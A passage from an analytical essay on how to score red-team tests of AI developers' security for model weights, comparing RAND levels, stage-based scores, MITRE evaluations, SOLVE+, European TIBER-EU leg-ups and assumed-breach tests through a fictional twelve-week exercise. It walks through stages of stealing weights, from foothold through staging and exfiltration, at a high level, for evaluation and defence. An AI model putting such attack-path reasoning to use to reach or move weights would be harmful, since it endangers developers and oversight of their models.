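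The rule therefore works best at RAND's third level, where a developer has only two layers and a good chance of keeping both intact. It may also be most needed there. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with recent security reviews told the *Financial Times* that both companies are at or just below the third level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same assessments as placing both companies below it. With eight layers, the rule is still a reasonable way to decide what to repair, but it is nearly useless for telling good developers from bad ones.

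### The incentive to declare few layers

If each declared layer is another chance to fail, a developer has a reason to declare as few as possible. Declaring fewer layers would not have made the fictional developer's weights any safer, but it would have passed if it had declared only the egress limit. It would also have passed if it had described access control and the egress limit as a single layer, since the red team never got past both.

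RAND's minimum numbers of layers are a partial answer. A developer that claims to be at the third level needs two layers, so it can't drop or merge one without giving up the claim. An outside reviewer could also reject a layer that the developer had obviously chosen because it was easy to defend. But this only works if the developer wants to claim a level, and RAND's report doesn't require it to.

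Developers' published commitments suggest that many would rather not be specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the policy of one developer that bases its security measures on RAND's report and promises to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors". That promise doesn't identify anything specific for a red team to defeat. The evaluation gives the policy 0% on whether it sets quantitative security thresholds to match the dangers of the developer's models.

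A regulator or a large customer could correct the incentive by setting the number of layers itself. It could also give developers credit for declaring layers beyond the minimum, and treat the loss of an extra layer as a fault to repair, not a failure. Without a measure like these, the rule would penalise the developers that are most open about their defences.

### A benchmark or a standard

RAND describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform, but not override, a security team's decisions. It also warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. A developer that cared only about the number of layers could build eight on the same software and gain almost no security over four. Anyone who fails a developer for breaking RAND's rule is therefore using the report in a way RAND did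 not intend.

This objection is fair against a regulator that copied the rule into law without further work, but weaker against the rule itself, because the reasoning doesn't depend on RAND's authority. A developer that declares an independent layer is claiming that the layer will protect the weights when everything else has failed. If a red team gets past the layer, the claim was false, whether or not any standard required the developer to make it.

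However, this reasoning does not show that the weights were in danger. On the earlier assumptions, a developer that loses one of four independent layers still has a 0.1% risk, compared with 1% for a developer whose two layers are both intact. Under RAND's rule, the first developer fails and the second passes, although the first is ten times safer against the same attacker. A reviewer should therefore report a failure together with the level the developer was claiming, and should not use the rule to rank developers at different levels.

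### The rule applied to the twelve-week test

On this view the fictional developer failed, because it had declared that access control would protect the weights even if every other defence had failed, and the red team gained read access with an employee's credentials. The foothold the red team was granted does not excuse the developer, since such a layer is supposed to hold against someone already inside. The developer would have failed even if the red team had stopped as soon as it could read the files, without moving 3.8 gigabytes out of the network. It would not have failed if the red team had got no further than the research cluster.

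The red team never tried to get around the egress limit, so the limit neither failed nor really passed. The developer should first check whether the credentials that opened the files could also have changed the limit. It should then repair access control, as RAND's third level suggests, by having even authorised staff work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. A stolen account would then no longer give direct access to the files. The new access control needs its own test, in addition to the test of the egress limit that supporters of the theft-only view would also ask for.

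## The view that progress should receive a graded score

The twelve-week test is a pass under the theft-only view and a failure under RAND's rule for layers. People who favour grading think the developer should learn more than pass or fail from three months of a skilled team's work. They would give the test a stage score, a number that depends on which stages the red team completed, so that staging a full copy of the weights counts for more than taking over one laptop.

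### What a yes-or-no result discards

Because of the egress limit, the fictional developer could have predicted the yes-or-no result for theft before the test began, so everything it learned from the test came from the earlier stages.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI models as attackers. Its benchmark, DeepRed, has ten hacking challenges, each with a final flag to capture. In early trials, no model captured the final flag in any challenge, so a yes-or-no score would have been zero for every model. With credit for partial progress, the ten models compared in the paper scored between 5% and 35%.

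*A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises* (Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues, 2020) applied several scoring formulas to the same people. One exercise imitated a red-team test with six sub-goals and a 12-hour limit. The all-or-nothing formula gives zero to anyone who misses the final goal and gives everyone else 1 divided by the number of steps in the shortest route.

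| Trainee | Sub-goals reached | All-or-nothing | Share of sub-goals | Average of share and speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science student | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Junior tester | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Senior tester | 6 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.92 |

The all-or-nothing formula gives the junior tester and the student the same score. It also gives the senior tester only 0.17 for a perfect result, because the route had six steps. Andreolini and colleagues conclude that different purposes need different scores, and they favour the average of share and speed for red-team exercises.

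Grading also makes it easier to compare one year's test with the next. Suppose a developer's improvements cut the chance of a theft during a test from 10% to 5%. If it recorded only whether each theft succeeded, it would need about 430 tests before the change and 430 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the same improvements cut the chance that a red team reaches the research cluster from 80% to 40%, about 20 tests on each side would be enough. Even 20 is more than any developer is likely to pay for, so a comparison between two annual tests will be rough. Grading also helps only if progress through the early stages is related to the chance of theft.

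Hwang and Bush (2015) make a similar point for the American military in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*. They recommend metrics that change when an organisation adds a new defence, and warn that metrics that don't change distract from the purpose of the assessment.

### Counting completed stages

The simplest stage score is a count. In DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues divided a published solution to each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a credential or gaining control of a first account. They defined each checkpoint by its outcome, so a model gets credit whichever tool it uses. Each checkpoint is either passed or not, and the score is the number passed.

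People can apply such a list consistently. Two of four raters independently marked each of 60 logs, and their overall agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had one language model summarise each log and another mark it. The best pair agreed with the human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.78), but one of the summarising models left out so much evidence that the marks were worse than chance. Reviewers of a weight-security test would probably also agree about which stages the red team had completed, but choosing the stages is harder.

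A count treats every checkpoint as equal, and in DeepRed the early ones were much easier. The models made most of their progress in the first 20 of at most 60 actions and then tended to get lost. A score of 35% is therefore mostly credit for the opening moves. (Al-Kaswan and colleagues used mostly cheap models from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now.)

The list also assumes that attackers follow one route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges with a single solution path, and say that a challenge with several paths needs a separate list for each. A real company has many paths to its weights, so a red team that found a shortcut past the research cluster would score lower for the steps it skipped.

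Finally, the score depends on how finely someone divides the attack. If the fictional developer split "employee credentials" into an ordinary account and an administrator's account, that part of the attack would count double, even though the company's security would be the same.

### MITRE's record of each step

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations show how much the unit of counting can matter. Since 2018 MITRE has imitated known hacking groups to test commercial security products, and has published how each product handled each step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of run. In a detection run, the attack continues uninterrupted while MITRE records whether the product detected each step and how well it explained what was happening. In a protection run, the product may block the attack, and MITRE records the step at which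 it did so.

When a product blocks an attack early, nobody learns how it would have handled the later steps. MITRE has addressed this by cutting the attack into short sequences and running each one separately. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that in the 2024 round this let readers see how well a product blocked each portion. For the following round, AhnLab's *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7* lists three possible results: "Protected", "Not Blocked" and "N/A", meaning MITRE did not run that part of the test. Scorers of weight security need an "N/A" category too, because if a red team never reaches the egress limit, recording the limit as a success would give the developer credit for a defence that nobody tested.

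A defence may well look weaker when a red team tests it alone, in a short sequence, than it would at the end of a long intrusion. In the 2022 round, products blocked 95% of attempts in each of the first two protection tests. The next three tests used pieces of what had been one continuous attack in the detection run, and the rates fell to 73%, 55% and 68%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing context, since a product that has detected four suspicious steps has more evidence for blocking the fifth. Those tests also used stealthier methods, so the size of the effect is unclear.

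In December, MITRE (2025) published the results of its latest completed round for company networks. MITRE imitated a criminal group, Scattered Spider, and a Chinese state espionage group, Mustang Panda, and emphasized blocking more than before. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes seven protection tests, which measured whether a product stopped the attack before the intruder could steal credentials or gain lasting access. One test consisted entirely of harmless activity, and three of the eleven products wrongly blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test because the attacker's actions were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's. Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it was taking part in this year's evaluations.

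MITRE does not total the results or rank the products, on the grounds that organisations have different needs and should use the evidence to decide which product suits them. A simple total also has a technical problem. Forrester points out that ordinary users perform some of the steps too, so a product that raises an alarm at every step isn't necessarily the best one.

The companies that sell the products supply the missing totals themselves. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round. Shen and colleagues found that those 20 steps contained 174 substeps, of which the product missed 22. It recorded the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of them. The product therefore scored 100% by steps, 87% by substeps recorded and 37% by substeps that raised an alarm.

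### Fixed points for flags

The organisers of a test can decide in advance how many points each stage is worth, rather than counting every stage equally. Cyber-defence competitions do this with flags. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide* sets out the rules for contests at Iowa State University, in which teams run a network while a red team attacks it.

Flags make up 20% of the overall score. Each defending team starts with full marks and loses 100 points whenever the red team captures a flag or plants one of its own. The defending team can earn back up to 50 of those points by explaining exactly how the attack succeeded and how it will prevent a repeat. The red team judges the explanation. Another 10% depends on whether the team's defences and reactions would be acceptable in a real organisation. The remaining 70% is for running the network well, which includes keeping services available,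 writing documentation and handling users' requests.

These proportions make sense for teaching people to run a network, since the network has to be usable. They would be absurd for scoring the security of model weights, because a team that lost every flag could in principle still finish with 80% of the marks, or 90% if it explained every loss perfectly.

The refund is still worth adopting, because a developer whose staff can reconstruct how the red team reached the research cluster is in a better position than one that has to learn this from the red team's report. But the refund should not apply to the last stage, because even an excellent explanation does not recover a stolen copy of the weights.

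### Points for difficulty

Fixed points still need a basis, which could be the difficulty of each stage. The most developed difficulty-based scheme is SOLVE+, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. *Introducing SOLVE+* presents version 0.5, an early draft published for comment.

SOLVE+ covers six capabilities: finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them, gathering intelligence, staying undetected, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Test designers score each step before anyone attempts it. They divide the six capabilities into 21 narrower ones and score each from 0 to 10, using a table that describes what each score means in practice. For example, a step gets 0 for breadth of search if the attacker already has the target's address, and 10 if the target actively hides and almost nothing about it is apparent at first. A weighted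 average then combines these scores into one for each of the six capabilities.

The formula for combining the capabilities in a step is:

step score = ln(Σ e^*c* − (*n* − 1))

Here *c* is the score for each capability and *n* is the number of capabilities, which is five because planning is scored separately. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score makes every extra point a 2.7-fold increase, so the hardest capability dominates the sum. The natural logarithm, ln, converts the sum back to the original scale. A capability that the step doesn't need scores 0 and adds *e*^0, or 1, to the sum. If a step needs only one capability, subtracting *n* − 1 cancels the 1s from the other four, so a capability score of 3.0 gives a step score of exactly 3.0.

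Suppose a step scores 3.0 for exploiting a flaw and 1.9 for staying undetected. If we leave out the capabilities that score zero, the sum is 20.1 + 6.7 − 1 = 25.8, and its logarithm gives the step a score of 3.2. If both scores are 3.0, the sum is 39.2 and the step scores 3.7. Ordinary addition would give 4.9 and 6.0.

Irregular applies the same formula to the step scores to score the whole operation, then adds one-fifth of the planning score. Planning has its own term because linking the steps is a separate skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the tests that SOLVE+ was made for, notes that a model can do well at separate tasks and still fail when it must carry them out in sequence. Dividing by five limits planning to two points, a figure Irregular calls its current best estimate.

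Its worked example is a ten-step operation that MITRE wrote to imitate APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The total score is 5.4, within the range Irregular considers manageable for an experienced security researcher. Planning scores 4.2, which contributes 0.84 to the total. The hardest step, at 3.4, is moving to a second machine with stolen credentials. Collecting and removing data from the first machine scores 3.0, and collecting data on the second scores 0.8.

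No single step changes the total much. By back-calculation from the published figures, the ten steps together contribute about 4.6, and deleting the hardest one would lower the total only from 5.4 to about 5.0. Irregular describes the total as "coarse by design" and reports each step's score beside it, because two very different operations can reach the same total.

SOLVE+ measures how difficult an attack is, not how much the defender loses. The step that scored 0.8 could collect the most valuable files. Likewise, staging a copy of the weights is fairly easy for a red team that can already read them, but it leaves a thief one stage away from having the model. Irregular designed the scale to rate tests of AI models and never offered it as a measure of a company's security.

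If a score adds up the difficulty of the stages a red team completes, it is unclear whether a high score is good or bad. The red team gets more points for harder stages, so a developer that strengthens its access control loses more points when the red team defeats it. Yet losing the weights to a beginner is much worse than losing them to a team of experts. Hwang and Bush propose that a decision-maker should be able to tell whether a higher value of any metric is better or worse, and a sum of difficulties fails this test.

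Difficulty is more useful as a label. A report could record that an attack rated 4 for difficulty defeated access control, and that the red team attempted nothing harder. That would fit well with RAND's security levels, which depend on the strength of the attacker. The label would not cover attacks that require physical presence, such as entering a data centre, because SOLVE+ leaves them out.

### Points for closeness to the weights

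The alternative is to base the points on what the defender stands to lose. Hwang and Bush suggest ranking an organisation's data stores by importance and using the ranking to rate each attempted theft. One of their example measures is the total value of the files an attacker opens or moves to an exit point.

This measure works for an organisation with many files of different value. An AI developer has one set of files that matters far more than the rest, so the measure jumps from almost nothing to its maximum when the red team first opens the weights. In the twelve-week test, this happened at the fifth stage. Staging a copy of the weights and moving it out would not have changed the score.

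A developer that wants to distinguish these stages can instead give points for closeness to theft, for example by doubling the points at each stage. Doubling makes sense if an intruder who completes any stage has a 50% chance of completing the next, because each completed stage then doubles the chance of an eventual theft and therefore the expected loss. If the chance at each stage is 25%, the points should quadruple. Nobody has good figures for these chances, so the choice of multiplier is largely a guess.

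eSecurity Planet's *Latest MITRE Endpoint Security Results Show Some Familiar Names on Top* floated a similar idea for the ATT&CK Evaluations. Twelve of 22 companies had stopped every protection test they faced, but a tally of attacks stopped does not distinguish a product that blocks malicious software on arrival from one that blocks it after it has stolen credentials. The article suggested a score that would also reflect how far the attacker got.

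### Objections to a total

Summing points across tests wrongly treats losses as additive. With one point per stage, a developer whose red teams gain only a foothold in each of four tests gets eight points, while a developer that loses its entire model in one test gets seven. No number of compromised laptops is equivalent to a stolen model, so any total in which laptops outweigh a model is wrong. SOLVE+ reduces this problem by letting the hardest step dominate, but it measures difficulty, so a score for losses would need its own formula.

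High marks in the early stages can also hide a fatal gap. Suppose a reviewer scores two developers' defences out of ten at each of the seven stages. One gets 8 for each of the first six stages and 7 for the last, and the other gets 9 for each of the first six and 1 for the last. Both average 7.9, but the second developer has almost nothing to stop a thief who is already at the last stage, where an employee with access to the weights would start. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem in MITRE's results. A simple count treats all missed steps of an attack as equal, even though missing one step can leave a defender unable to connect what came before it with what came after, while missing another makes no difference.

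A graded score may also lead developers to work on raising their score rather than protecting the weights. If blocking a foothold earns as many points as blocking read access, a developer will be tempted to work on whichever is easier. Security companies have done something similar in MITRE's evaluations. Forrester reports that those claiming 100% have typically shown only the flattering results, used settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treated the exercise as a contest. Some products used to raise thousands of alerts in a single scenario, which improved their detection figures but would have overwhelmed a real security team. MITRE responded in 2024 by adding harmless activity to the tests and publishing the number of alerts.

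SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) noted that several of the eleven companies still boasted of 100% rates. AhnLab put its figure in a title and mentioned further down that its accuracy on harmless actions was about 90%. Techzine reported that the average score in 2025 was close to 100%, which suggests that the test no longer separates good products from better ones. The average was high partly because weaker products had left. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of participants fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, but the companies that withdrew from the last round also included Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks.

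Hwang and Bush warn that mediocre assessments "result in systems that just meet success criteria", and they advise organisations to let their metrics evolve. But changing the scale makes it harder to compare results over time, which was the reason for having a score. Shen and colleagues had this problem because MITRE changed its categories and its method of counting between rounds. A developer can avoid it by keeping the full record of each test and rescoring old tests when the scale changes.

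### A profile instead of a total

The developer can avoid most of these objections by using the same record to report a result for each stage, without a total, so that a fatal gap stays visible. The report would say whether each stage was completed, stopped or untested, how long the red team took, and whether the defenders noticed. Readers can check the last stage if they care only about theft, or look for a defeated layer if they follow RAND's rule.

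SE Labs, a British testing company, follows complete attacks in PIVOT, its new test of security products. According to Poireault, it intends to distinguish a product that noticed an attack, one that interrupted the attack before it could do significant harm, and one that noticed but let the attacker go further. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

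A profile of results by attack stage leaves readers to decide what the results mean. Forrester says that security staff often struggle to interpret MITRE's evaluations, partly because MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. If specialists have trouble with evaluations of products they use every day, legislators and company boards will have more trouble with a table of attack stages. Someone will then combine the results into a total score, probably the party with the most to gain from it.

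A developer that reports a profile should also publish an outside reviewer's interpretation of it, based on criteria the two agreed on before the test. A total score is easiest to defend as an internal measure for one developer, if the stages, the length of the test and the skill of the red team stay about the same. It is much harder to defend as a way to compare developers, because their networks and the routes to their weights will differ.

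### Two scores for the twelve-week test

The fictional developer could score its test by giving one point for each stage, or by starting with one point and doubling it at each stage. The table counts only stages that the red team finished without help. It also includes an imaginary second test a year later. By then the developer has repaired its access control, but somebody has left a copy of the weights in online storage that anyone with the address can read. The red team finds the address during its reconnaissance and downloads the whole model.

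| Stage | Equal points | Doubling points | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reconnaissance | 1 | 1 | Completed | Completed |
| 2. Foothold | 1 | 2 | Granted | Not needed |
| 3. Employee credentials | 1 | 4 | Completed | Not needed |
| 4. Research cluster | 1 | 8 | Completed | Not needed |
| 5. Read access to the weights | 1 | 16 | Completed | Completed |
| 6. A copy staged inside | 1 | 32 | Completed | Not needed |
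| 7. A copy outside | 1 | 64 | Begun | Completed |
| Score with equal points | | | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Score with doubling points | | | 61 of 127 (48%) | 81 of 127 (64%) |

With equal points, the red team's score falls from 71% to 43%, so the developer appears to have improved a great deal even though the red team stole its model that year. With doubling points, the score correctly rises, from 48% to 64%, but a complete theft still earns less than two-thirds of the points because the red team skipped the stages it didn't need. The developer could fix this by awarding every point for a completed theft, and the second test would then score 100% under both schemes.

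That fix doesn't help with the first test, where the red team still scores above 50% under some schemes but not others. The scores also depend on what counts as finishing a stage. If a scorer counted moving out 3.8 gigabytes as completing the seventh stage, the equal-points score would rise from 71% to 86%, and the doubling score from 48% to 98%.

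## What a test shows when the red team is helped or starts inside

In the first test, the control team gave the red team its foothold, and the red team might never have got in alone. The red team still gets full points under both scores for the four stages after the foothold. Whether those points are fair depends on what a success means after a red team has had help. European bank regulators have detailed rules for giving such help and a clear view of how to interpret the successes that follow.

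### Flags and leg-ups at European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests of banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms. EU law requires some of these firms to undergo such tests, normally about every three years. Besides the red team and the control team, each test involves a test manager from the public authority that oversees it and a company that researches who might attack the firm and how.

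The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) has the parties agree on the flags once this research is finished, and the red team then writes attack scenarios to fit them. Each scenario specifies the attacker to imitate, the attacker's motive, the business function under attack and the flags to capture. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires at least three scenarios that together threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the firm's systems and data. Stealing model weights would be a confidentiality scenario, with one flag beside the weights and probably others on the way to them.

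The red team plans each scenario in three phases, "in, through and out". It enters the firm's systems, moves through them and does what it came to do, then withdraws. Copying the weights to an outside server would therefore belong to "through", not "out". But *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide from mnemonic, a security company that runs these tests, uses "out" for the work on the target systems. Under either definition the phases are too broad to score, so the flags have to provide the detail needed for scoring.

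The active part of the test lasts at least 12 weeks, not counting the planning and the report. That is long for a commercial test but short for an intrusion, so the ECB expects red teams to get stuck. It gives three reasons why they might:

- They have run out of time for a stage.
- They don't know enough about the business.
- The firm has successfully defended itself.

The red team may receive help, called a leg-up, if it has no other reasonable way to continue and both the control team and the test manager agree. The parties discuss possible leg-ups before the test, and the plan records what each would involve, who would grant it and by when. The control team can choose what kind of help to give, but it should not hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

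The results mean very different things depending on which of the three reasons led to the leg-up. A team that ran out of time may have been a day from succeeding. If the team didn't understand the payment system, a real attacker could have spent months learning about it. Only the last reason is evidence that a defence worked. If the log records a leg-up without the reason for it, readers can't tell which reason applied.

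### A captured flag as a lesson

Under the ECB's framework, a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" but should show all parties the firm's strengths and weaknesses. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires a list of the flags the red team reached, those it didn't reach and any leg-ups it was given. Within ten weeks of the end of active testing, attackers and defenders go through the scenarios together step by step. They also discuss what the red team could have achieved with more time and resources. The firm then writes a plan to fix what they found.

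Leg-ups make most sense when the purpose of the test is to learn, because refusing one then mostly wastes the firm's money. If each captured flag counted against the firm, the control team, which consists of the firm's own staff, would have a reason to delay every leg-up or to grant a foothold that led nowhere.

mnemonic gives an example from one of its own tests. Its red team spent weeks trying to break in through a small number of public-facing servers and found no way in. It asked the control team to set up the access on its behalf, the authority agreed, and the team completed the whole scenario from there. mnemonic expects some readers to call this cheating, and replies that the goal is to maximise what the organisation learns, which the red team would not have done by spending its remaining weeks on unlikely flaws.

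The European rules also show that a law can require testing without setting a pass mark. The authority approves the summary of each test and sees the plan for repairs, so it can follow up without declaring a pass or fail. This would work less well for an agency that had to decide from one test whether a developer could safely keep a dangerous model.

### The smallest useful leg-up

mnemonic's main advice is to give the least help that gets the scenario moving again. It ranks leg-ups in three types. Information comes first, such as the address of a system that the red team could have found with more time. Next is assistance with something the red team can't do within the limits of the test. Access to a machine or an account is the last resort.

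One of its cases shows why the order matters. The red team controlled a server that a few powerful administrators occasionally used, and it wanted their credentials. Waiting for one of them to log in might have taken too long, so the control team asked another administrator with the same permissions to do so. The red team still had to steal the credentials. If the control team had given the red team a password, the defenders would have had no theft to detect.

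In a test of weight security, a larger leg-up also leaves more stages untested. If the fictional developer's control team had only told the red team what software the company used, the red team would still have had to break in to gain a foothold. Instead, the control team gave it an ordinary account, so the test skipped the foothold stage. An account on the research cluster would have skipped the next two stages as well.

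mnemonic records each leg-up under a code, with a description, the reason, the type, what disadvantage it makes up for and whether the authority has approved it. It also records an activation requirement, which is what the red team must do before it receives the help. For the access to the public-facing server, the requirement was two weeks of failed attempts from outside, followed by an information leg-up that also led nowhere. This is probably the most useful entry for a scorer, because it gives the defence credit for a definite period of resistance.

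Some help never appears in such a log because the red team gets it before the test begins. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, lets each firm's control team decide how much to tell the red team. Firms with more complex structures generally explain more at the start, while others hold information back to see what the red team can discover. A description of the network has the same effect whether the red team receives it on the first day or in the fifth week, so the log should record it in either case.

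Small leg-ups use up test time. If a red team in a twelve-week test gets stuck at four stages and must spend two weeks on each before it can ask for help, it spends eight weeks on stages it doesn't complete alone. A developer that mainly wants to learn about the defences close to the weights may prefer to start the test there.

### Tests that start inside

At RAND's third security level, the red team starts with employee credentials and the system's design and code, and can ask for more. RAND doesn't require the team to wait, or to try and fail, before asking.

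RAND grants the credentials to test insider threats, whereas a leg-up compensates for a red team's lack of time or money. A dishonest employee already has an account, so a red team that starts with one has no unfair advantage over the attacker it is imitating. The same account would give a large unfair advantage to a team imitating a foreign hacker. Readers therefore need to know which attacker the red team was imitating to interpret the result.

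Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose splitting the attack into two exercises. They address secret tampering with AI models, such as training a model to insert flaws into the code it writes, rather than the theft of weights. Such an attack usually requires breaking into the developer's systems and then corrupting the model, and few teams are good at both. They suggest that teams from the US intelligence agencies attempt the break-in, while specialist companies start with "various levels of access" and attack the models. The companies would work on a copy of the training system, because attacking a real training run could ruin it. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this makes the exercise less realistic.

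They would also run the model attacks in rounds. In the first, the attackers get full access to the system, knowledge of its defences and plenty of time. Later rounds take away these advantages to find the least protection that still lets defenders detect and block the attack.

This reverses the European method, which starts with little help and adds more when the red team gets stuck. In a test of weight security, the first round would start at the server that holds the weights, the next at the research cluster, and the last outside the company. The first round in which the red team failed would show roughly how much access a thief needs. However, the team would carry what it learned about the defences into later rounds, so those rounds would need new people or would make the developer look weaker than it is.

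Some American tests of government cloud services also start from granted access. FedRAMP's *Penetration Test Guidance* (2022) lists six mandatory kinds of test, two of which use accounts that the cloud provider supplies. In the first, testers attack the provider's management systems with the highest permissions available to any customer. In the second, they receive two complete customer environments and try to get from one into the other. Schellman, a company that carries out FedRAMP tests, quotes official wording for another test, which starts inside the provider's corporate network and treats an employee's workstation as already compromised. This test is the closest of the three to an assumed-breach test of an AI developer, though it isn't among the six in the 2022 guidance.

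FedRAMP's 2022 guidance also removes obstacles for the testers. Providers let them past blocking devices such as web application firewalls, and set email filters to deliver their phishing messages. The phishing test is meant to measure "user compliance, not email security". If one in five employees who see the message hands over a password, the result is 20%. If a filter stopped 95% of a real attacker's messages, the attacker would get passwords from only 1% of the employees targeted.

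FedRAMP's newer rules are stricter. Under *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), providers should not weaken the security of their systems to make an assessment easier. The rules apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March, and *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* extends them to penetration tests. Supplying an ordinary customer account is probably still acceptable, since it leaves every defence in place, but letting testers past a firewall is harder to justify. The ECB similarly allows leg-ups that grant access but not ones that disable controls.

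| Test | What the red team starts with | What the test can't measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECB, no leg-ups | Its own research and whatever the firm tells it | How hard that information is to get |
| RAND, third level | Employee credentials, design and code | How hard those are to get |
| RAND, fourth level, manual exfiltration | The server that holds the weights | Every defence before that server |
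| Banerjee and Aarne, model attacks | An assumed level of access | The break-in, which another team tests |
| FedRAMP, customer accounts | The highest customer permissions | How an attacker would get such an account |
| FedRAMP, phishing | A message in the employee's inbox | The email filter |

### What a result from inside proves

To steal the weights, an outsider has to get a foothold and then get from there to a copy outside the network. The chance of theft is therefore the chance of a foothold multiplied by the chance of theft once the attacker has one:

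P(theft) = P(foothold) × P(theft | foothold)

The vertical bar means "given". An assumed-breach test measures only the last term. Suppose two developers have the following chances in a given year:

| | Chance of a foothold | Chance of theft from a foothold | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Developer B | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The two developers are equally likely to lose their weights, but a red team that starts inside would succeed ten times as often against B. So an assumed-breach test alone can't show which of two developers is safer. FedRAMP deals with a similar problem by requiring assessors to give a higher risk rating to compromises that start from public access.

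The test does put a ceiling on the total chance of theft, which can't exceed the chance of theft from a foothold because the chance of getting a foothold can't exceed 100%. If A's figure really is 2%, its total risk stays at or below 2% even if every attacker gets in. If a new kind of phishing raised both developers' chance of a foothold to 50%, A's total risk would still be 1%, but B's would be 10%. This is a strong reason to test from inside, since a developer has more control over its internal defences than over what attackers invent next.

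We can learn little about that ceiling from a single test. If a red team starts inside once and fails, we can rule out only a chance of theft above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten failures in ten independent tests would lower that limit to 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 failures in 299 tests, which is more than any developer will pay for. A failed attempt is useful mostly for its details, such as which defence stopped the red team and whether the team had any idea how to get past it. A successful attempt is more useful because it reveals a route that the developer can close.

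The result also depends on which foothold the control team grants. Suppose that in a year an intruder could gain one of three:

| Foothold | Chance of getting it | Chance of theft from there | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An office laptop | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| A researcher's laptop | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| An administrator's account | 0.5% | 40% | 0.2% |

If only one of these happens in a given year, the total chance of theft is 1.1% and the chance of some foothold is 45.5%. The average chance of theft from a foothold is 1.1 divided by 45.5, or 2.4%. A test that started from the researcher's laptop would give an estimate four times as high, and one that started from the office laptop would give an estimate less than half as high. The control team should therefore choose the starting point before the test, explain why a real attacker could reach it, and not generalise from one kind of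 foothold to all.

A less obvious difficulty is that attackers who gain a foothold tend to be more skilled than attackers in general. Suppose 100 groups attack a developer. Ten are highly skilled. Five of them get in, and one of those five steals the weights. The other 90 are mediocre; 2% of them get in, and none gets any further. About seven groups gain a foothold, so the true chance of theft from a foothold is about 15%.

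Now suppose the developer gives all 100 groups a foothold. The ten skilled ones commit two thefts and the rest commit none, so the chance of theft from a foothold appears to be 2%. Multiplying that by the 6.8% chance of getting a foothold gives a total risk of 0.14%, when the true figure is 1%. A mediocre red team that starts inside will make a developer look safer than it is, because the intruders who get in on their own are mostly more skilled. The error is largest where a foothold is hardest to get. For the same reason, a red team that needed help to get in may be a poor guide to what a real intruder would do next.

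### A rule for recording help

The formula can be extended to any number of stages. The chance of theft along one route is the chance of completing the first stage, times the chance of completing the next one from there, and so on. A red team's result tells us about a stage only if the team attempted that stage, and it tells us most if the team did so without help. A record of the test should therefore mark each stage in one of three ways:

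- Unaided: the red team attempted the stage and received no new help with it.
- Aided: the red team attempted the stage, and the control team then supplied something it needed, which might be the result itself.
- Untested: the red team did not attempt the stage, either because it never got that far or because the control team gave it the result in advance.

The mark describes the conditions, so the record needs separate entries for what happened and for any earlier help the stage depended on. Without the entry for earlier help, a stage marked "unaided" would seem to be one the red team could have reached from outside.

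Suppose the red team in the twelve-week test tried to break in for three weeks before the control team granted the foothold. The record would look like this, with the last stage split in two:

| Stage | Mark | Result | Earlier help it depended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reconnaissance | Unaided | Completed | None |
| 2. Foothold | Aided | Not achieved in three weeks, then granted | None |
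| 3. Employee credentials | Unaided | Completed | Granted foothold |
| 4. Research cluster | Unaided | Completed | Granted foothold |
| 5. Read access to the weights | Unaided | Completed | Granted foothold |
| 6. A copy staged inside | Unaided | Completed | Granted foothold |
| 7a. A copy outside, within the egress limit | Unaided | 0.19% moved out in two weeks | Granted foothold |
| 7b. A copy outside, around the egress limit | Untested | None | Not applicable |

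The red team still completed five stages, but only one from outside. It completed the other four in a row from a granted foothold. Those four are direct evidence of what a dishonest employee with similar access could do. They also show what an outsider could do after breaking in, but the red team didn't break in itself.

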